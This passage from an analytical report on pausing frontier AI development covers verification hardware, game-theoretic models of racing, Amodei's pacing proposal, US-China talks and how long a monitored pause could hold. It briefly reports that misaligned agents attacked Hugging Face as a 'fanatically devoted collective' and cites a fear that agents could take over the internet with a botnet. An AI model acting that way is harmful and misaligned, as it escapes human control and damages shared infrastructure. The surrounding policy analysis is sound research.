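| Attacks on verification equipment by a hired team | In progress on a small cluster |
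| Wiping a machine's memory to remove hidden work | First test done, too slow for regular use |
| Complete confidential system for a data centre | On paper |
| AI review of code for banned research | Similar tools exist for finding bugs |
| Plan A's network of inspected sites | On paper |

The pilot belongs to Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes how the firm is combining network taps with repeated calculation on a rack of Nvidia H200s. A start-up called Lucid Computing runs the test cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the equipment and publishes both its failures and its successes. This is the right kind of test, because equipment that works when everyone is honest may still be useless between rivals. Amodo's first attempt to wipe a rack's memory took about a day and seems to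 have left over 100 terabytes untouched.

A data centre with 100,000 chips is far larger than a rack. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on the connections between a data centre and the outside world would cost less than 0.01% of the site's value. Traffic inside the building is much heavier, and he would introduce taps there in stages. The field is also tiny. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a 2026 workshop at which about 40 people tried to agree on what to build.

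If a halt had to start in early 2027, rivals could count chips at known sites, keep inspectors there and watch for secret construction. These measures might be enough for a few months, when the main task is to confirm that the largest data centres have stopped training, but not for several years of restraint on research. The worked model uses a 0.8 chance that verification would hold, which looks too high for a long halt. At 0.5, with the other inputs unchanged, deferral would be worth about 0.83. Restraint now would be just as hard to verify unless it began while secret projects still needed human researchers.

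Governments could improve those odds before they agree on anything by telling engineers which claims they most want to verify. Amodo says it needs this guidance. Officials might want to verify that a site is only running existing models, for example, or that a company's internal model has passed certain tests. Equipment for one claim may be useless for another, so engineers who guess wrong could lose a year of the time Plan A allows for the whole job.

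## Judging whether competition removes the will to stop

Even if rivals could verify a halt perfectly, each would still have to want one. Without that willingness, the other conditions in the worked model add nothing to the value of deferral.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but if both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had. Many people think the AI race works this way. Two countries might prefer that both go slowly, but each trusts its own safety work more than its rival's and wants to win if there is no catastrophe, so both rush.

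Carlsmith thinks this may make the situation look harder than it is. Suppose a country believes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country should probably rush too, because winning lowers the risk and leaves it in charge if humanity survives. But if the rival holds back, rushing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, which may outweigh the benefits of winning. Each country would then do whatever it expected the other to do. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will help if he expects the other to, and will otherwise hunt a hare alone.

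Which game the countries are playing depends on how much each minds the other winning. Suppose a country values extinction at 0, a surviving world that it leads at 1, and a surviving world that its rival leads at v. Suppose joint restraint leads to a world valued halfway between 1 and v, and each country is equally likely to win if both rush. With Carlsmith's risks, the country's expected values are as follows.

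| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × (1 + v)/2 | 0.4v |
| Country rushes | 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.2v |

If its rival rushes, a country does better to rush, whatever the value of v. If the rival holds back, the country does better to hold back too when v is above about 0.11, which makes the game a stag hunt. When v is lower, it does better to rush, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. So on these numbers, a country can strongly dislike its rival winning and still prefer to hold back if the rival does.

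To hold back, the country also needs enough confidence that its rival will do the same. At v = 0.5, it should hold back if it thinks the chance of this is above 46%. At v = 0.2, the chance must be above 84%. Verification helps by raising this confidence. Talk can lower it, and Carlsmith warns that if each side says the other is certain to defect, the prediction can become self-fulfilling.

He also describes a more hopeful case, in which a second rushing project adds so much risk that a country should hold back even while its rival rushes. The added risk must be large unless the country is nearly indifferent about who wins. The risk with both rushing would have to exceed about 73% at v = 0.5, or 62% at v = 0.9.

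Governments' beliefs about the danger may matter more than any of this. At v = 0.5, a government that thinks its own rush carries less than a 25% risk will rush even if it thinks a joint slowdown would remove the danger entirely. A government that sees no danger won't want a joint slowdown.

No authority can deter countries from rushing by penalising them, as a national law can with companies. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage could restrain countries instead, since a country gains little from rushing if its rival can wreck the project. Carlsmith considers this arrangement dangerously unstable, because it would stop working once a country learned to defend against sabotage.

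### How many competitors there are, and what they know

A developer in a race can cut corners on safety as well as choose whether to stop. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety a developer would give up. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

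Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, so it also adds ε/n to its expected loss from disaster. These effects balance when

s = μ/(en)

or at full safety if that number is above 1. If every team knows every other team's capability, the leader can afford only as much safety as its lead over the second team allows. Its safety level is that lead divided by e, again up to a maximum of 1.

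The table gives the chance of disaster from the model's formulas when μ = 2.

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually increase the danger. More surprisingly, so does more information about the teams' capabilities, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners that uninformed teams lack. But more teams can make the race safer if capability matters enough and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors than against one. With the importance of capability set at μ = 5 and enmity at e = 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3%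 with five.

Later work mostly agrees about the effect of the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. People also seem to respond to their position in a race, judging by the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026).

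The result about information does not necessarily count against verification, which depends on openness, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* have no agreement to protect. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to reach one. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also summarises a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms can keep to a safe pace or race ahead. In that model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Publishing who is ahead may therefore make a race worse before there is an agreement, while hiding it may undermine an existing one. Inspectors would avoid much of both problems if they confirmed that a training run had stopped without revealing how good the model is.

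### Spending a lead, or dropping out

A developer can slow down without waiting for an agreement in two ways. If it is ahead, it can do what Carlsmith calls "burning a lead", which means slowing down and using the time for safety, but not so much that anyone overtakes it. It can also drop out, which means slowing or stopping even though rivals will pass it.

A leading developer can slow down only by the length of its lead before rivals catch up. Anthropic's lead over its American rivals is a few months at most, and the company estimated in May that American models were at least several months ahead of China's. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no American lead could cover. He works at the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A. Using its own model, the group estimates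 that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues, though Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

A developer must also gain a lead before it can use one, and every developer that tries adds to the race. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He defends the strategy as a "race to the top", in which a careful company puts pressure on others to match its practices. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this works but objects that it also makes rivals race towards superintelligence. As Amodei says, a company in second place can apply some of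 the same pressure, which weakens the argument for being first.

Dropping out has no such time limit. A developer might do it because it won't risk destroying humanity even if somebody else will, or because it wants to act as it hopes others in its position would. It could also put more of its resources into safety research and give the results away. But the companies still racing would pose the same danger as before, and the developer would have less influence over them.

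### What would follow if Anthropic paused alone

People who want Anthropic to pause by itself hope its rivals would follow. In one version of the proposal, the company stops capability research for three months, moves everyone to safety work, lets outsiders verify the pause, and asks its rivals to join. Supporters point out that Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, have suggested they would stop if others did. They also doubt that slower companies could catch up in three months.

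Opponents think the company could make this gesture only once. If nobody joined and it resumed having achieved little, people would take its next warning less seriously. It would also have lost revenue, and perhaps staff and access to governments. Some opponents would rather save the gesture until more researchers at other companies are worried.

Supporters also argue that it may not matter who leads. If alignment needs only a sufficiently capable AI to work on it, any leader would solve it, since no company wants to lose control of its own models. If alignment is extremely hard, every leader would fail. This argument leaves out the cases in between, where a careful developer succeeds and a careless one doesn't. Carlsmith's gap between 50% and 60% is one such case.

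His numbers also give the minimum chance of a general slowdown that would justify a pause. Suppose the risk is 50% if Anthropic continues and wins, 60% if it pauses and a rival wins, and 10% if its pause sets off a general slowdown. Counting only extinction, the pause is worthwhile if it has more than a 20% chance of setting off that slowdown. If there were a 10% chance of a general slowdown even without the pause, the pause would have to raise that chance above 28%. If Anthropic were only 5 points safer than its rival, so that the risk after a failed pause was 55%, the original 20% threshold would fall to about 11%. A company that overestimates how much safer it is than its rival will therefore be too reluctant to pause.

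The pauses of 2026 were only a weak test of this, since they were short and covered part of the work. Other companies kept launching models during them. Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek released an experimental version of its V4 Flash model on 21 August, while OpenAI's largest run was still on hold. On 30 September, a day before OpenAI's second pause ended, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which 9to5Google described as its new frontier model. Developers plan launches long in advance, so these dates don't show that anyone sped up to take advantage of the pauses. They also give no sign that a rival's pause made anyone wait.

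### Amodei's September essay and the replies

A company gives up less by publicly calling for a joint slowdown than by stopping alone. Amodei (2026) made such a call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

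He proposed three steps, none of which meant halting training. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do even if the others did not. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

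Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. They can learn a lot from current models, so he now believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This reasoning supports having deferred alignment until now and slowing down at this point. He also says that coordinated pacing would not reduce developers' commercial advantage or the United States' lead. That claim makes the plan easier to support, but it is true only if the other developers slow down too.

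His rivals replied quickly. Altman agreed on the need for pacing and promised evaluators the same access, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman matched the first step, which slows a company very little, and Musk committed to nothing. xAI had also raised $20 billion to speed up its work.

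Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares AI companies' situation to that of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max because of pressure to catch up with Airbus. The comparison is apt in that Boeing had strong reasons to value safety and its reputation. But AI executives, unlike Boeing, have been warning about their products in public. Their warnings would be more convincing if they had also accepted a limit that put them at a disadvantage.

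President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports that China's state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. That description has some basis in the plan. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei would not let a slowdown help China overtake the United States, and he backs export controls on chips and chipmaking machines.

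This condition can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, because an offer that fully protects the leader's advantage may give the follower no reason to accept. The table above assumed that joint restraint leads to a world halfway between the two countries' preferences, which is worth 0.75 to each at v = 0.5. If China expected joint restraint to lock in its place behind the United States, it might value the result at only 0.55. Holding back would then be worth 0.9 × 0.55, or 0.495, slightly less than the 0.5 from rushing alone.

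### The argument for staying ahead of China

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), published in May, argues that the United States could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China if it tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from training their models on the outputs of American ones (distillation). In a close race, Anthropic expects companies to release models without proper checks and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. It also thinks talks with China would go best if the United States had a large lead.

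*Racing to the Precipice* supports the first of these claims, since in its model the leader's safety grows with its lead. But the leader in that model uses its whole advantage for safety, whereas Anthropic wants the country to maintain its lead, and the same months can't do both. If the United States had an 18-month lead and spent 12 months of it on alignment, it would have six left, which is about the position that Anthropic finds dangerous today.

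The US lead over China may be less fragile than the political debate suggests. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules proposed so far would cost the United States perhaps 1–2%, while it has a tenfold advantage in compute. This is a good answer to anyone who opposes ordinary safety rules because of China, but it doesn't cover a long halt, which most of its advocates want China to join.

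Slowing American AI companies might also slow Chinese ones. *America First* suggests that pacing American companies would probably slow open models in the rest of the world, although it calls the idea speculation. If Chinese companies rely on distillation as heavily as Anthropic claims, they would have less to copy while American companies waited. That would help during a slowdown, but Chinese companies could still do their own research.

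### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI risks, but not the pace of development. In September they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, with the next meeting by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*; The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). The White House calls the dialogue the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and Beijing calls it the China-US AI Dialogue.

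By mid-November the channel was still not working and officials were relying on direct contact with each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). That same week, days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, the United States announced an agreement with nine partners to protect AI supply chains from theft and smuggling. China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

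After the US and Chinese leaders met on 19 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Washington will keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

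By the start of December, the two countries had promised a hotline, reached an unwritten understanding about weapons, and planned to share methods of testing models. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump as saying that both sides want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". Trump also repeated to reporters that whoever wins will win everything that matters, and said he would oppose rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP, in the report carried by The Straits Times, that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought that Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, which fits Anthropic's view that a lead helps negotiation.

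Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. In a stag hunt, a pause is a sensible first move because it gives China evidence about what to expect and the United States can reverse it. But a pause would use up some of the US lead and would require a president who believes the danger is large, and Trump has called the technology "almost completely good".

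### Whether the will to stop is growing or shrinking

One interpretation of events in 2026 is that every month of racing makes a halt less likely. Companies that sell shares take on investors who expect growth. Secrecy also increases, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this makes it harder for the public to debate the risks. The paper also warns that the developers most willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, so the people with the strongest will to stop could lose influence over the outcome.

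Companies have also helped create the political pressure that now works against a slowdown. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page advertisement that Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought in the *Washington Post* the day after attending Trump's inauguration. Its message to the president was "America Must Win the AI War". Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, changed his emphasis in less than two years, and on 22 November 2026 he published an essay warning that people might lose control of superintelligence. But Bessent's position that month was still "We must stay ahead".

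Visible danger may instead strengthen the will to stop, and opinion inside the companies has changed quickly. thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reports that many people became far more alarmed as they learned about the Hugging Face attack. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, introduced the employees' statement on pacing by writing "After the warning shots come the pleas". Wang's essay prompted Representative Yassamin Ansari to call for an urgent pause on advanced AI. Carlsmith expects such shifts to continue as AI affects more people's lives, and thinks that people who dismiss a halt rely too much on the current political mood. He cites the Allies' mobilisation of 60 to 80 million people in the Second World War as evidence of what countries can do when they feel threatened.

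The Allies in that example were fighting a common enemy, whereas a halt would require rivals to restrain themselves while trusting each other. Danger doesn't always encourage such restraint. Bessent called Chinese models dangerous and concluded that the best defence was for American companies to "continue at the frontier". An accident that a company admits to causing seems to make its own staff and competitors more cautious, while an attack blamed on a rival country gives people a reason to go faster. Whether a warning shot creates the will to stop may therefore depend on who gets the blame. A working hotline would also be useful here, since it could help governments tell an accident from an attack.

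On balance, the evidence suggests that competition has weakened the will to stop without removing it. Executives and employees increasingly say they would accept a slowdown if others joined, which is what people in a stag hunt would say. But people in a prisoner's dilemma would also have good reasons to say it, because it doesn't commit them to anything. Their response to a binding proposal would be better evidence, but nobody with the power to enforce one has made one yet.

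### Whether deferral feeds the race

Developers who defer alignment tell staff, investors and governments that better tools are on the way. Anyone who believes this will think it less dangerous to continue. In the example at v = 0.5, a government that put the risk of rushing at 50% would hold back if its rival did. If it lowered its estimate to 20% because of promises about automated research, it would rush whatever its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh's model leads to a similar conclusion, since low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out. Lowering the estimate does little harm if the promises are justified, but if they are not, deferral weakens the will to stop when a halt would be most valuable.

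thezvi argues that Amodei has to believe good practice can make the risks acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Amodei does write that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland considers the companies' plans for using AI to speed up safety research "nebulous", and doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence with high confidence. If he is right, such statements encourage rivals and governments to take a risk that they would otherwise avoid.

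But developers have plenty of other reasons to race, and would probably do so even if nobody had proposed an automated alignment researcher. Working with more capable models has also frightened some of the people who build them. Amodei saw no use for a slowdown in 2023, but later called for one because of the behaviour of systems that didn't exist then.

Deferral is most likely to intensify the race when a developer publicizes the tools it expects to have but doesn't say what it will do if they don't arrive. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki was more candid in September, when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). When a developer publishes an assessment like this with each claim of progress, and states what would make it stop, its rivals have less reason to assume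 that continuing is safe.

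## Estimating how long the ability to stop will last

A pause that two countries both want and can verify might still fail after a year or two, because cheating gets easier as the pause goes on. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how long such a pause could hold. His model has a leader and a follower, and the key variable is the response window, the time one country has to react if the other secretly resumes work.

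### Why a halted leader stays ahead longer than its lead

A follower advances through its own research and by learning what the leader has already discovered, which Gan calls diffusion. Let G be the gap in capability between the two, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the share of the remaining gap that diffusion closes each month. If the leader stops, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG. Diffusion is fast at first and then fades as less remains to learn from the leader, while the follower's own research continues at speed a.

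If the gap is G₀ when the leader stops, then after t months it is

(G₀ + a/δ) · e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens after

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

Here u is the ratio of the follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. The leader's raw lead is the time the follower would take to close the gap at its initial speed, G₀/(a + δG₀). The follower slows as diffusion fades, so T* is always longer than the raw lead, by a factor of (1 + u) · ln(1 + u)/u, which grows with u.

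For example, suppose the initial gap is 100 units, the raw lead is six months, and u is 3.9. The follower starts by covering 16.7 units a month, of which its own research supplies only 3.4. It covers 10 a month at the halfway point and 3.4 just before it catches up. The follower takes 12 months to cover the 100 units, twice the raw lead.

Gan takes the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time from judgements by the AI Futures Project, and infers from them that diffusion supplies about 80% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured the catch-up time. If these estimates are right, a developer that stops alone has more time than the length of its lead, the limit used in the previous section. The extra time disappears if the follower relies on its own research, or if it closes the gap at once by stealing the leader's model.

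### What cheating is worth

Now suppose both countries pause. Gan gives each the same four payoffs:

| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout: it cheats and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Cooperation: both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Racing: both advance | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waiting: it pauses while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

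Survival is worth 1 to each country. Sole control of the technology is worth another 4, which the two countries split equally if both pause or both race. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is 90% if neither races, 80% if one does and 60% if both do. Racing reduces a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Because a country gains more by racing while the other pauses than it does when both pause, this is a prisoner's dilemma rather than a stag hunt.

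Monitoring makes cheating less attractive. Suppose inspectors would discover a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and the other country has a response window of w months. The chance that they find nothing in time is e^(−mw). A country caught in time faces a renewed race, worth 1.0, and otherwise it gets 3.2. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 · e^(−mw) + 1.0 · (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least about 0.032, which means inspectors would have to find a secret project in about 31 months or less on average.

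Each country also has to prefer the monitored agreement to racing. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept an m above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. With a shorter window, monitoring strong enough to deter cheating costs more than each country gains by cooperating.

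### How the window closes

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause and that a developer needs four times the compute to double its research speed. The research speed available to a secret project therefore doubles every year. The official capability gap stays the same throughout, but a project that starts later takes less time to cross it.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost of enough monitoring | Does the agreement hold? |
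|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | No |

The catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need, even though neither has cheated and the leader is still just as far ahead.

A detection standard that works in the first month can be useless later. If inspectors guarantee to find any secret project within ten months, the leader is safe at the start, but a follower that secretly resumed work at month 12 would overtake the leader before the inspectors reported it.

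The agreement also ends sooner if countries respond slowly to a breakout. The estimate of 18.9 months assumes that a country restarts its own programme as soon as it learns of one. If restarting takes one month, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it takes two, the agreement lasts until month 10.9, eight months less than with an immediate restart.

Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect of the improvements Gan considers. If the cost halves, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement holds until month 31.8. The model stops there because Gan assumes a 36-month pause, and from that point a country that cheated couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart. If the cost doubles, the countries can't agree even at the start.

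The countries can also commit to equal safety research and verify it. In Gan's main case, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader does at full speed. If the follower matched the leader's safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause would fall by about a third, from 2.3% to 1.6%. Gan applies the same cut to the 10% risk in the payoff table, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting and monitoring is worth more to both sides, so the agreement lasts until month 25.5. This improvement particularly suits a plan that defers alignment, because the purpose of the halt is to do safety research.

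Compute may also grow more slowly than the fourfold a year Gan assumes. *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI trends, reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that total AI chip capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Repeating Gan's calculation with 2.6-fold growth moves the last date from month 18.9 to about month 26.

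### How far to trust these dates

The payoffs are assumptions, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence supports his values for survival and control. Small changes to them greatly affect how long the agreement lasts. If the leader could expect 55% of the control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would gain less from cooperating, and the agreement would fail at month 10.8. At 60%, it would fail at month 2.9.

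The follower in the main case is also very weak, with its own research equivalent to what the leader could do with 1.7% of its compute. The American advantage over China is closer to tenfold, by the estimate in the previous section. If the follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and keeps the six-month lag, Gan's other cases imply that the agreement fails between month 2.5 and month 8. A follower with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so no agreement could start at the baseline monitoring cost.

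Gan assumes the follower always has 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. If that time instead shrinks as compute grows, and 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage, the last date for stopping is month 12.4.

In this model, monitoring can also deter breakouts without reliably preventing them. At the minimum level needed for deterrence, 68% of breakouts would succeed, and countries hold back only because the 32% chance of failure makes cheating a poor bet. A government that miscalculated, or was willing to gamble, would therefore have a good chance of getting away with a breakout. Limiting the success rate to 10% would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, that would cost 5.2, while each country gains only 1.5 from cooperating. The cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than 70% before both countries would pay for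 it.

The threat to restart must also be believable. Gan's payoff table uses milder risks than his simulation, in which a race from the start of the pause has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. At that risk, a country would rather let a cheating country win than race against it, so the threat isn't believable until safety research has made racing less dangerous. With the simulation's risks, an agreement could hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. When Gan lowers the risk from racing to 28%, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement fails almost immediately. The 18.9-month estimate depends on governments believing that the danger justifies a pause but that they could still risk a race if another country cheated.

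Gan makes the time left to stop look too short by assuming that a leader is beaten once the follower passes its frozen model. In his simulation, a leader that pauses for all 36 months still reaches the final level of capability first, at month 39.6, even if the follower cheats from the first day. This is because the follower has nobody to learn from after it takes the lead, and its own research is slow. Being overtaken during the pause would be decisive only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for example to cripple the leader's data centres.

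Most of these corrections move the date earlier, but they shift it by so much that no single month should be used as a forecast. The date is less well supported than the mechanism behind it, which is that a fixed lead provides less and less time as long as compute grows during a pause.

### Better algorithms make a secret project smaller

A new algorithm or better training data can let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI calls this saving a compute efficiency gain. If efficiency improves threefold in a year, a violator needs a third as many chips to match the capability of last year's training run in the same time.

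Threefold a year is close to the usual estimate. The eight-month halving time from Ho and colleagues, cited earlier, implies a factor of about 2.8. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists that figure with Amodei's guess of about fourfold and Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of threefold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six.

Some newer estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the least compute needed to reach a given score has fallen. Unlike Ho and colleagues, it includes improvements in training after pretraining. It finds a 16-fold or 60-fold drop per year, depending on how the results are averaged. The author expects about 20-fold over the following year but would not be surprised by anything from 2-fold to 200-fold.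 *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares individual pairs of models and gets a median of about tenfold, using a method it calls quite unreliable.

The difference matters because inspectors find large sites more easily than small ones. Suppose a frontier training run needs 100,000 H100s. The table shows how many months it will take before developers can get the same result in the same time with only 10,000 chips (which intelligence services could probably find), 1,000 (which they might miss) or 100 (which they would probably miss).

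| Yearly efficiency gain | 10,000 chips | 1,000 chips | 100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months | 75 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 24 months | 36 months |
| 20-fold | 9 months | 18 months | 28 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months | 20 months |

Two real models suggest that the higher rows are possible. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which was trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a tenth as much. It scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, against 150 for GPT-5, a difference well within the margin of error. But Epoch labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative, and OpenAI may not have been trying to reach that score with as little compute as possible.

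Fast catch-up also depends on having a more capable model to copy. Distillation can help a violator reach the frozen frontier but not go beyond it, so the high estimates better indicate how soon a secret project could catch up, and the low estimates how fast it could advance after that. A halt that also covered research would slow both.

A very small violator gains less from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements help only in large training runs. For runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, efficiency may have improved only 20-fold in a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in the estimate by Ho and colleagues. This makes hobbyists less worrying, but not governments, whose secret projects would be many orders of magnitude larger. Progress has also been uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch to the transformer architecture that language models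 now use accounts for 72% of the measured gain on a logarithmic scale. A violator might therefore gain little for years and then a great deal from one idea.

### Open-weight models give a violator a head start

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and train it further, without needing the compute that the original developer used for pretraining. Training the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 took nearly six times the compute that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for any new run, yet someone violating the treaty could download it for free. With 16 H100s, they could add another 10²³ FLOP of training, the draft's limit on further training of existing models, in about ten weeks.

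How much this helps depends on how far open models are behind the best closed ones.

| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability index | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, August 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 4–7 months |
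| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber capabilities | 6–7 months |

*How far behind are open models?* suggests that the results differ partly because developers of open models may have trained on public benchmark questions or tuned their models to do well on them, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Private benchmarks avoid much of this problem, but outside companies often run the open models for these tests and may run them badly, which would exaggerate the lag. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, reported a lag of eight months, which also supports the longer figures. Six to ten months seems a reasonable range for general ability. The lag may be shorter for hacking, according to the British results reported in Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026), which also notes that users can remove an open model's guardrails.

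These figures are raw leads, meaning they measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as the best open ones are today. If closed developers stopped and open ones didn't, the open models would probably take longer than that to catch up, for the same reason that Gan's follower does. At his ratio of two, a lag of six to ten months would take 12 to 20 months to close.

A halt that exempts open models can only temporarily limit access to frontier capabilities. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. After that, officials can't stop people from using those capabilities by controlling data centres.

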